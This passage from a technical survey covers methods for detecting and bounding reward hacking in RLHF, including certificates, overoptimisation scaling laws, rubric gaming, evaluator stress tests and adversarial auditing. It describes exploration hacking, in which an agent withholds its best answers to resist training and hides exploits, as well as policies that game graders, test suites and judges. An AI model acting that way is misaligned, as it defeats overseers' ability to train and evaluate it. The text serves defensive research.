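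Adaptive methods have weaker statistical support than a fixed linear design. Liu and colleagues note that the optimal-design methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these are for deep networks. The choice of each comparison also depends on earlier results, so standard confidence intervals may not apply without correction. Adaptive methods are also limited to the available comparisons. In the two-feature example, an adaptive method could detect that the effect of length is uncertain, but could not reduce that uncertainty until someone added answers of other lengths.

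Exploratory data collection adds such answers. Developers can ask for longer and shorter versions of an answer, sample from other models, or train a policy to find high scores and label its outputs. For agents, they can add teammates' work to the prompt, including accepted cheats. The guarantee then covers more policies, but many labels go to outputs that no policy in use would produce. Under the d/√T rate, reaching the same regret with 20 features takes 100 times as many labels as with 2. In the worst case, the developer needs that many labels even if 18 of the features don't affect the reward, because nobody knows this before the labels arrive.

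Exploration also depends on the policy making its best attempts. AISI describes a possible failure called exploration hacking, in which an agent deliberately withholds its best answers so that training will not change its behaviour. Such an agent could also keep exploits out of the data and use them later. AISI asks whether this happens in practice, and suggests drawing many samples from a separate, trusted model to estimate what a policy should have been able to find. This estimate is only a lower limit, so it could miss exploits the trusted model cannot find.

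## Certificates computed for a particular grader or policy

Some methods compute a number for a finished grader or policy, such as how far the grader would have to change before it reversed a verdict, or how low a policy's true reward might plausibly be. This takes few or no new labels. Each number has a precise meaning, usually narrower than "this grader is safe to optimise".

### Randomised smoothing

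Image classifiers can change their answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against such changes. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, there are two possible answers, and the more common one appears with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the majority answer then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

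R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 if 90% of the noisy copies agree, and 1.16 if 99% do. If the boundary between the two answers were flat, 90% agreement would put the input 1.28 standard deviations away from it. The proof shows that a flat boundary is the worst case.

The number of copies limits the radius. If 1,000 copies all agree, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 1.37 when σ is 0.5. The guarantee covers the majority vote, but the original classifier may still change its answer on a single input. The calculation does not use the correct answer.

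### Reversing a training step

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reward models. In a common form of training, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and the grader scores them. An answer's advantage, A, is its score minus the group's mean. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If the grader gets the sign of A wrong, training reinforces a worse-than-average answer.

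Instead of altering the input, Ono and colleagues ask what would happen if the grader were slightly different. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of features that the earlier layers produce for the answer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Write h̄ for the group's average features. Changing the weights by δ changes the advantage by δ·(h − h̄), which is at most the length of δ times the distance between h and h̄. The smallest change that can flip the sign therefore has length

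Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

No change to the weights shorter than the certified sign-preservation radius can flip the sign of an answer's advantage. An answer with an advantage of 0.3 whose features lie at a distance of 2 from the average has a radius of 0.3 / 2 = 0.15. Randomised smoothing gives the same result. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each weight would give the advantage a standard deviation of 0.2, so its sign would survive 93% of the time. The smoothing formula multiplies σ by the number of standard deviations corresponding to that probability, which gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15.

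The radius depends on how the features are scaled. If a developer divides every feature by ten and multiplies every weight by ten, the grader gives the same scores, but every radius becomes ten times as large. A radius can help compare answers under one grader, but a fixed threshold could not certify graders in general.

The guarantee is also limited to changes in the last layer. Ono and colleagues proved that, to a first approximation, the radius for changes to all the grader's parameters is no larger than the last-layer radius. They could not compute the all-parameter radius for larger reward models because it requires a separate gradient for every answer. When they added random noise to the whole model, answers with a larger last-layer radius kept their sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports using the last-layer radius to rank answers, but not as a guarantee against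 changes elsewhere in the network.

### Training with the radius

The training method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the error in the weights that the developer wants to allow for. This gives the least favourable advantage that any last layer within ε would assign to that answer. With ε = 0.05, the advantage of the answer in the example falls by a third, to 0.2. With ε = 0.3, the multiplier is −1, so training discourages an answer that the grader scored above average. Such reversals are intended, since the method sets ε so that a chosen fraction of the answers in each batch have a radius below it. In the best setting for the smallest policy, that fraction was 40%.

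Ono and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled the comparisons used to train the grader and later judged how often each policy's answers beat reference answers. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and following general instructions (AlpacaFarm). They compared SignCert-PO with Dr.GRPO, the same training without the correction, and with three other methods. UWO lowers scores where several reward models disagree, BSPO discourages outputs that the base policy would very rarely produce, and AdvPO lowers scores using an uncertainty estimate that requires the grader's training data. The table gives win rates in per cent.

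| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
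| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings. Its lead is large for Pythia 1B and the smaller AlpacaFarm policy, but for the two 3B policies it is small enough to be due to chance. An independent judge, Gemma-3-27B, ranked the methods in the same order for Pythia 1B but gave lower win rates, with 43.7% for SignCert-PO and 25.1% for AdvPO.

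Most of the gain on Pythia 1B came from avoiding a late collapse. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point during training and then fell to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. A developer who could see the true reward would have gained much of the difference by stopping Dr.GRPO early. A simpler version of SignCert-PO that weighted answers only by the size of their advantage, ignoring the distance between features, reached 54.3%.

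SignCert-PO did not always prevent gaming. With a very small KL penalty, the true reward collapsed with or without it. The grader overfitted when Ono and colleagues trained it on 20 times as many comparisons, and SignCert-PO's win rates then ranged from 43% to 56% across all settings, below Dr.GRPO's 64%. Choosing the best settings required the true reward or a stand-in for it, as with Huang and colleagues' method.

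### A confidently wrong grader

The formula for Δ does not include the true reward, so at a given feature distance, an exploit's radius grows as the grader overrates it more. Suppose the grader scores an exploit 0.9 above the group's mean and its features are again at a distance of 2. Its radius is 0.45, three times that of the first answer, and with ε = 0.05 it keeps 89% of its advantage, compared with 67% for the first answer.

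Ono and colleagues argue that exploits often have unusual features, which would increase the distance and shrink the radius. They illustrate this with an artificial problem that has eight possible answers, two of them exploits with unusual features. But in their language-model training, answers with small and large weights differed little in distance and a lot in the size of the advantage. The method therefore mostly discounts answers that the grader scored close to average, and barely discounts the highest-scoring answers, where severe exploits would be.

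Experiments with particular graders still found some link between stability and accuracy. On the base policy's outputs, the grader agreed more often with the stand-in for the true reward when an answer had a larger radius. During training, the grader made sign errors less often with SignCert-PO than with Dr.GRPO. But the radius would certify the true sign only if the true reward were a weighted sum of the same features, with weights less than Δ away from the grader's, and nobody can establish that by examining the grader.

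### Proving a policy aligned with a short test

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, assume that the features are right and ask how few questions are needed to prove a robot aligned. The human's and the robot's rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, but the weights may differ. The robot is rational, meaning it takes only actions that are best under its own reward. It is aligned if every policy that is best under its reward is also best under the human's.

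The tester works out the questions from the human's reward. In each state, the tester takes an action a that is best for the human and an action b that isn't, and calculates the discounted feature totals expected after each, Φ(a) and Φ(b). If the robot's weights w′ satisfy

w′·(Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair, the robot is aligned. The inequality has to be strict, because a robot whose weights are all zero would be indifferent between all actions and might do anything. Many of the conditions follow from others, so the tester can drop them and keep a short list. The robot can then reveal whether it meets the remaining conditions by stating which of two courses of action it prefers.

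In one example, a robot crosses an island to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for each ordinary square and 50 for each square of water. A rational robot is aligned on this island, whatever its exact weights, if it answers two questions correctly. The first checks whether it would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and the second whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

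This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, because the test covers only the best policies under the robot's reward. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the grader and the true reward both ranked A highest, so the grader would pass. Yet the grader still ranked two policies that nearly always chose A in the wrong order. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover training that stops slightly short of the best policy.

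Watching the robot act is a weaker test than asking about its preferences. A policy that randomises may take the right action during the test and a wrong one in the same state later, so observed actions alone can never prove exact alignment. Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built environments are enough to check approximate alignment in every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to read the robot's entire policy in both.

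People can seldom write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from choices between pairs of simulated driving manoeuvres. When the choices were also simulated, the best tests classified every candidate reward correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot using real people's choices produced a test that was 72% accurate.

Language models break these assumptions. Nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum gives the true quality of an answer. Brown and colleagues reply that a neural network can learn complex features, and that robots can ask for more features when the existing ones fail to explain what people want. But a network trained on biased comparisons may lack the feature that separates a true answer from a convincing false one. Language models also needn't choose every output by maximising a single reward, so their answers to test questions may not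 predict what they do elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that behaviour in a test can verify a hypothesis about a model only if no other hypothesis would produce the same data. A model that answers a short test well but behaves badly outside it produces the same test results as an aligned one. Brown and colleagues can rule out such a model only because they assume rationality.

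### Bounds over all the rewards that fit the data

Bayesian methods keep many candidate rewards instead of one. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of reward weights, and update it on human behaviour to get a posterior. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the posterior to calculate an upper bound on how much worse a policy is than the best one under a demonstrator's unknown reward. They drew many rewards from the posterior, calculated the policy's loss under each, and used a high percentile of the losses, such as the 95th, as the bound, with a small margin for sampling error.

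On 200 random navigation tasks, the 95th-percentile bound was at least as large as the true loss about 98% of the time. With one demonstration, it exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average, while an earlier worst-case bound exceeded it by 143. In a driving simulation, the bound ranked three policies correctly from one demonstration of safe driving. It was 0.85 for a policy that drove safely, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them.

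These percentages depend on a model of the demonstrator. A parameter c describes how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action, from 0 (random) to infinity (perfect). When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the method assumed a near-perfect one (c = 50), the bounds often fell below the true loss. Values of c between 1 and 10 gave accurate bounds. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used bounds of this kind to let robots determine when they had seen enough demonstrations.

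The original method had to solve the whole task again for every candidate reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced Bayesian REX, a version fast enough for Atari games, in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a neural network on 12 ranked demonstrations, froze everything except its last layer and computed a posterior over that layer's weights. A policy's predicted return under a candidate reward is then the candidate's weights multiplied by the policy's average feature totals, which need to be computed only once. A laptop could generate 100,000 candidates in about five minutes. The lower bound on a policy's return is the 5th percentile of its predicted returns across the candidates.

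They then tested whether the bound can be used to detect gaming of the learned reward. In both games below, a policy that does nothing survives for thousands of steps and collects a small learned reward at each one, although its true score is zero.

| Game and policy | True score | Average predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained policy | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
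| Beam Rider, does nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout, weakest partly trained policy | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout, trained on the learned reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, the average predicted return favours a policy that does nothing, but the lower bound reveals the problem. In Breakout, the lower bound ranks the idle policy above a weak but honest one, and ranks last the policy that is by far the best. No demonstration had scored more than 32, so the data could not rule out that the best policy's unfamiliar behaviour was bad. The bound was therefore measuring unfamiliarity as much as gaming. Brown and colleagues corrected this by adding just two ranked examples, one from the best policy and one from the idle policy, which raised the best policy's bound to 289.1 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5.

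The same calculation is possible for a language-model grader. Ono and colleagues show that if distances between last layers account for the grader's training data, their radius becomes the number of posterior standard deviations between an answer's advantage and zero. At 1.5 standard deviations, the sign has about a 7% probability of being wrong. That figure assumes that some last layer on the existing features gives the true reward. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) derives risk bounds for much more general theories, but similarly assumes that the prior gives the true theory a probability above zero. If the true reward depends on something the features omit, its probability starts at zero and more data cannot raise it. Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as this kind of problem, in which developers make decisions with a misspecified model.

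### A ceiling measured by another learned model

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to find and remove gaming after training. They first train a network to pick out the trained policy's answer from a set in which the other answers come from the base policy. The network's scores approximate the reward that the policy seems to have been trained to maximize. They then split each score into contributions from many features, some of which people can interpret, such as needless caveats or stock refusals. They count a feature as a hacking feature if it raises scores on known examples of gaming and its contribution there is more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. The total contribution of these features is the "hacking" part of the score, and the rest is the "clean" part.

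One of Beigi and colleagues' four repair methods retrains the policy to maximise the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a ceiling ε, usually 10 to 20% of its original value. A penalty grows when the average is above the ceiling and shrinks when it is below. They write that this gives "a guarantee that hacking stays below ε at convergence".

The guarantee is close to true by definition, since the penalty can't settle while the average is above the ceiling. The argument doesn't show that training will converge. The ceiling also limits only the average, so an average of 0.1 could mean 0.1 on every answer, or 10 on one answer in a hundred and 0 on the rest.

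More seriously, the score that the ceiling limits is itself the output of a learned model. In Beigi and colleagues' tests, that model scored a random gamed answer above a random ungamed one 86 to 91% of the time, depending on the type of gaming. They measured this before the policy had any reason to avoid the hacking features. Retraining rewards the policy for keeping the score low, which it can do by gaming less or by gaming in ways the features don't capture. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of gaming, which limits its use against kinds that nobody has anticipated.

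Their measurements of the repaired policies are better evidence than the guarantee. In a synthetic test, a separate model's score for true quality rose from 3.52 to 4.35 with the ceiling. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. A repair method with a fixed penalty and no ceiling did slightly better on both, at 4.38 and 8.2%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) has a sounder statistical basis. It trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. After training a policy under a cautious harm limit, it checks whether an upper confidence bound on the finished policy's average harm score stays within the limit. This check doesn't depend on convergence. But a policy that has learned to write harmful answers that the cost model rates as harmless will also pass.

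### Why certified robustness does not imply security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness gives classifiers less security than its name suggests. A certificate gives a distance of an input within which the classifier's answer will not change. It doesn't establish that the answer is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input. Their example is a useless classifier that returns the same answer 75% of the time for every input. Randomised smoothing still certifies all its answers, with a radius of 0.67σ. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search for errors.

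This applies fully to the sign-preservation radius, which can certify an exploit as readily as a good answer. It also applies to newer work on language models. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) strengthens certificates against random rewording of prompts, but those certificates also measure the distance to a boundary between answers.

Certificates for small changes to an input are even less suited to gaming than to the attacks that Cullen and colleagues discuss. An attacker must stay close to a genuine picture to go unnoticed, but a policy in training can write an entirely different answer, which a certificate covering small edits to an ordinary answer doesn't address. Weighting training by the radius might also favour errors that are stable under changes to the grader. In most of Ono and colleagues' settings the benefits outweighed any such harm, but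 SignCert-PO did worse than ordinary training when the grader was overfitted.

The objection applies less directly to value alignment verification and Bayesian bounds, since both concern the true reward. Their weakness is that they assume the true reward is a weighted sum of the features provided.

Cullen and colleagues conclude that the absence of a certificate may be the only reliable and useful information that certification provides. For a learned grader, an answer with a very small radius is a good candidate for a trusted label, because a slightly different grader would reverse the verdict. A developer who labelled only those answers would miss the grader's confident errors, so the developer also has to label some of the answers that the grader scores highest.

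## Experiments that optimise against a grader

Developers can also test a grader by optimising a policy against it and measuring the true reward along the way. Measuring the true reward with human labels is expensive, because developers need enough labels at each level of optimisation to detect small differences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large model's scores as the true reward.

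### A model in place of the truth

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, as their "gold" model. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for checking. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

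They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early rise and β the later fall. Gao and colleagues link them to different kinds of error. If a grader's only errors were independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the grader's score but would never fall, so noise can explain a low α. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those the grader was trained on.

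According to the first formula, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a KL divergence of 6.25, or an N of about 1,400, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. The gain is still 1.16 at N = 60,000 and reaches zero only at about 200 billion draws. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger distances, because each training step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

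Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several on their data, so the fit to that data is weak support. The best-of-N formula has stronger support because they chose it after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger graders were more robust. With the policy and the number of comparisons fixed, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the grader grew. More data also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not.

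Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not game the grader noticeably sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-N did for the same change in gold score. Adding a KL penalty to training had the same effect as stopping earlier, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the base policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

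### More data, repeated rounds and rubrics

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers and gives no information about the others. A policy therefore cannot do better than to pick the best answer mentioned, and the best of m normal draws lies at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean on average. Separately, a KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). Together these limits give

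gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should set K to about log(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, that is about 7. A smaller K leaves some of the possible gain unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

The formula limits how much a policy can gain, not how much it can lose. A companion theorem shows that some policies come close to the limit, but only for a specially constructed dataset and grader. Neither result guarantees that a particular grader is safe at the recommended K.

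To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each grader, they found the N that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. For the smallest graders, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. Log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and could be told apart from √(log M) only with the larger graders. The pattern persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

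Under this rule, a little more protection takes much more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments also needed the gold score to find the best N. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and an idealised form of KL-penalised training that reweights existing answers, but they did not train any policies or use human labels.

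Developers can instead collect new labels as the policy changes. Suppose they divide the distance d into k equal rounds and train a new grader on fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of

βd × log k.

Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount, though Gao and colleagues expected this to hold only up to some limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and never eliminated it. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

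Many developers now train with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall in quality with rubric rewards when it tested policies outside their training distribution. Explicit criteria did not remove the problem because the judge may be wrong about whether an answer meets a criterion, or the criteria may leave out something that matters. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which policies learned to meet the literal criteria of a rubric while overall quality fell. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), He and colleagues had earlier seen models mislead the judge with long self-evaluations, and had added criteria to discourage this.

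*MetaRubric* (2026) trained policies with a small judge and tested them with a panel of three stronger judges. It identified a recurring error called vacuous credit, in which the judge gives a high mark for a criterion even though the answer contains none of the required content. It tested for this error by deleting the relevant content from answers, and found that some of the high marks remained. Removing vacuous credit could also change an answer's advantage from positive to negative.

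One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice. Another, *RubricArmor*, tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Whether accuracy predicts resistance

Optimisation experiments would be less necessary if a grader's accuracy on a fixed test predicted how it behaves when something is optimised against it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that it does. Graders that predicted held-out gold labels equally well also performed about equally well under best-of-1,000 selection, whether their accuracy came from model size or training data. But those held-out labels were for the base policy's own answers, unlike the labels in many benchmarks.

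*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* tested which properties of a grader predict how much a language model improves when trained on it. The experiment used an existing reward model as the gold standard and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on each of six graders. Five of the graders had been trained on different mixtures of answers from that language model, before this training, and answers from other models. The sixth was the gold model with its scores compressed, so that it ranked every pair correctly but gave most answers nearly the same score. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in gold score after one pass through the training prompts.

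| Property of the grader | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other models' answers | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Variance of its scores on the policy's own answers | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six graders, and one was perfectly accurate but deliberately slow to train on. The table also measures early speed, not resistance to gaming. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the less accurate graders and sometimes fell. Graders that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to cause gaming. A developer who wants to predict resistance to gaming should therefore measure accuracy on the policy's own answers, and repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

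### The limits of gold-model experiments

A gold model is itself a learned grader, and the graders trained on its labels may copy its mistakes. If the gold model overrates padded answers, the smaller graders learn to overrate them too, and a policy that pads its answers raises both scores. The experiment then records an improvement even though a reader would think the answers had become worse. The study by Wen and colleagues shows how this could happen. Its evaluators approved more wrong answers after the policy was trained, and a gold model trained on those approvals would score such answers higher.

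The error can also go the other way and overstate the fall. A heavily optimised policy produces answers as unlike the gold model's training data as the small grader's, so part of the recorded fall may come from the gold model's scoring errors. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people really want as their main limitation, and add that reward models may be substantially correlated with each other. The same caution applies to the language-model results of Laidlaw and colleagues and of Ono and colleagues, who also used a stronger model as the true reward.

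Even with a perfect gold model, a fitted curve can fail beyond the range it was fitted on, so it is not a bound. Suppose a grader is exactly right except on one in a million of the base policy's outputs, which are worthless but get the highest score. Best-of-1,000 returns one of these exploits 0.1% of the time, so a curve fitted up to N = 1,000 would barely reflect them. The rate rises to 6% at N = 60,000 and 63% at N = 1,000,000, which the curve would not predict. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction shows that their graders had no such rise in exploits in the range tested, but it does not rule one out beyond that range or in other graders.

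The policies were also weak by current standards. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a grader, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

In gold-model experiments, ordinary optimisation has to come across a grader's weaknesses. Other methods look for them directly. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, start from the idea that a deserved score should survive a change in layout. Their Evaluator Stress Test makes five versions of an answer with the same content but a different format, and five with the same format but altered content. The answer's format sensitivity is its score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and its content sensitivity is its score minus the average for the versions with altered content.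 The test flags the answer as gaming if

G = format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity)

is above a threshold τ, usually 0.6. In one of the paper's examples, a clear summary had a format sensitivity of 0.08 and a content sensitivity of 0.15. Its G was 0.35, so it passed.

Automatic checks reject reformatted versions whose meaning seems to have changed. When people reviewed 100 accepted versions of each type, they judged 87% equivalent to the original.

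Akter and colleagues also give a formal guarantee. Write J for the judge's score and H for the answer's true quality on the same scale. They assume that, with high probability, a valid reformatting changes H by no more than δ, and that the automatic checks misclassify at most a share b of the versions. If G is above τ, the theorem then states that the average overrating is at least

J − H ≥ τ/(1 − τ) × content sensitivity − δ − b × m,

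where m is the largest change in score that any reformatting causes. With τ = 0.6, the factor in front of the content sensitivity is 1.5. Akter and colleagues put δ at up to 0.15, so at that value the bound is positive only if the content sensitivity is above 0.10, even with perfect checks.

The proof also needs the judge not to underrate the reformatted versions, an assumption the theorem omits. Suppose the judge correctly scores an answer 0.8 but underrates plain text and gives the unformatted version 0.5. The format sensitivity is then 0.3. If the content sensitivity is 0.15, G is 0.67 and the test flags the answer. With perfect reformatting and checks, the theorem implies that the judge overrated the answer by at least 0.225, although the score was correct.

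The bound is also uninformative when altering the content raises the score, because the content sensitivity is then negative. This happens in the paper's main example of gaming, an answer that the judge rated 8.2 out of 10 and people rated 5.1. Its sensitivities were 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content. G is therefore 1.63, though it should lie between 0 and 1, and the theorem's lower bound on the overrating is negative. A simpler version of the argument gives a positive bound here. If the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted versions and the checks are right, it overrates the original by at least the format sensitivity minus δ, which is 0.16.

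The test's measured accuracy is better evidence than the theorem. Akter and colleagues trained language models on four tasks against two fixed judges, and three people labelled 1,200 pairs of responses. The full system combines the stress test with two detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, and the other looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. The system caught 75.2% of the gaming, and 71.7% of its flags were right. The abstract gives slightly higher figures, 78.6% and 74.2%, which match the results for summarisation with GPT-4 as judge.

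These figures depend on how common gaming is. About 17% of the labelled cases involved gaming, and the system wrongly flagged about 6% of the rest. If only 1% of outputs involved gaming, and the system's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, one flag in nine would be correct.

The system's detectors also gave some warning during training, typically reacting three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61. When Akter and colleagues responded to flags by penalising format, changing judges or filtering data, people preferred the resulting answers 60.4% of the time, up from 52.1%.

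The stress test itself misses gaming that doesn't depend on format. Akter and colleagues assembled 150 cases each of three such kinds.

| Kind of gaming | Caught by stress test | Caught by correlation tracking | Caught by full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
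| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

Reformatting doesn't expose a confident falsehood, because it is equally convincing as a list or a paragraph. Correlation tracking finds many of these cases because it compares the judge with people, but it is only as reliable as their judgement. Removing the stress test from the full system lowered its F1 score, which combines the two detection rates, only from 0.734 to 0.694.

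### Adversarial Reward Auditing

A fixed set of format changes can find only the weaknesses it was designed for. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train one model to look for exploits and another to detect them. The same group developed IR³, a method for repairing policies after training.

The Hacker, a copy of the base policy, searches for exploits. It earns reward for a high score from a frozen reward model and loses reward if a detector, the Auditor, flags its answers or if they move too far from ordinary text. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal features as input instead of the answer's text. It learns to separate the Hacker's suspicious answers from answers that people preferred.

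Some of the Hacker's answers may deserve their high scores. To identify exploits, Beigi and colleagues look for answers that score above the one people preferred and whose internal features differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The Hacker and the Auditor train in turn, and the Auditor also keeps training on old exploits that were hard to detect.

In a second stage, developers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy. They multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine, so suspected exploits receive little reward. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

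| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens | Code answers that game tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did little harm to useful performance. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for ordinary RLHF, and the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. Two other language models gave similar results. The Auditor and the retrained reward model both used the Hacker's answers, so the data alone cannot explain the Auditor's advantage. Even with the Auditor, the policy gamed the coding tests almost five times as often as the base policy did. GPT-4 decided which code counted as gaming, so the measurement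 also relied on a learned grader.

The reward model's score barely separated genuine answers from exploits at the top of its range. Among 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that all scored above 0.85, the genuine answers averaged 0.91 and the exploits averaged 0.89. The Auditor's estimated probability that an answer was genuine averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. This suggests that a reward model's internal features can contain information about exploits that is missing from its final score.

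The Auditor's error rate is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified 4% to 7% of genuine answers and 5% to 9% of exploits. They also report an average AUC of 0.82, meaning it rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit 82% of the time. On the same answers, these error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.88, so the two sets of figures must come from different tests. The Auditor's accuracy therefore depends noticeably on which exploits it faces.

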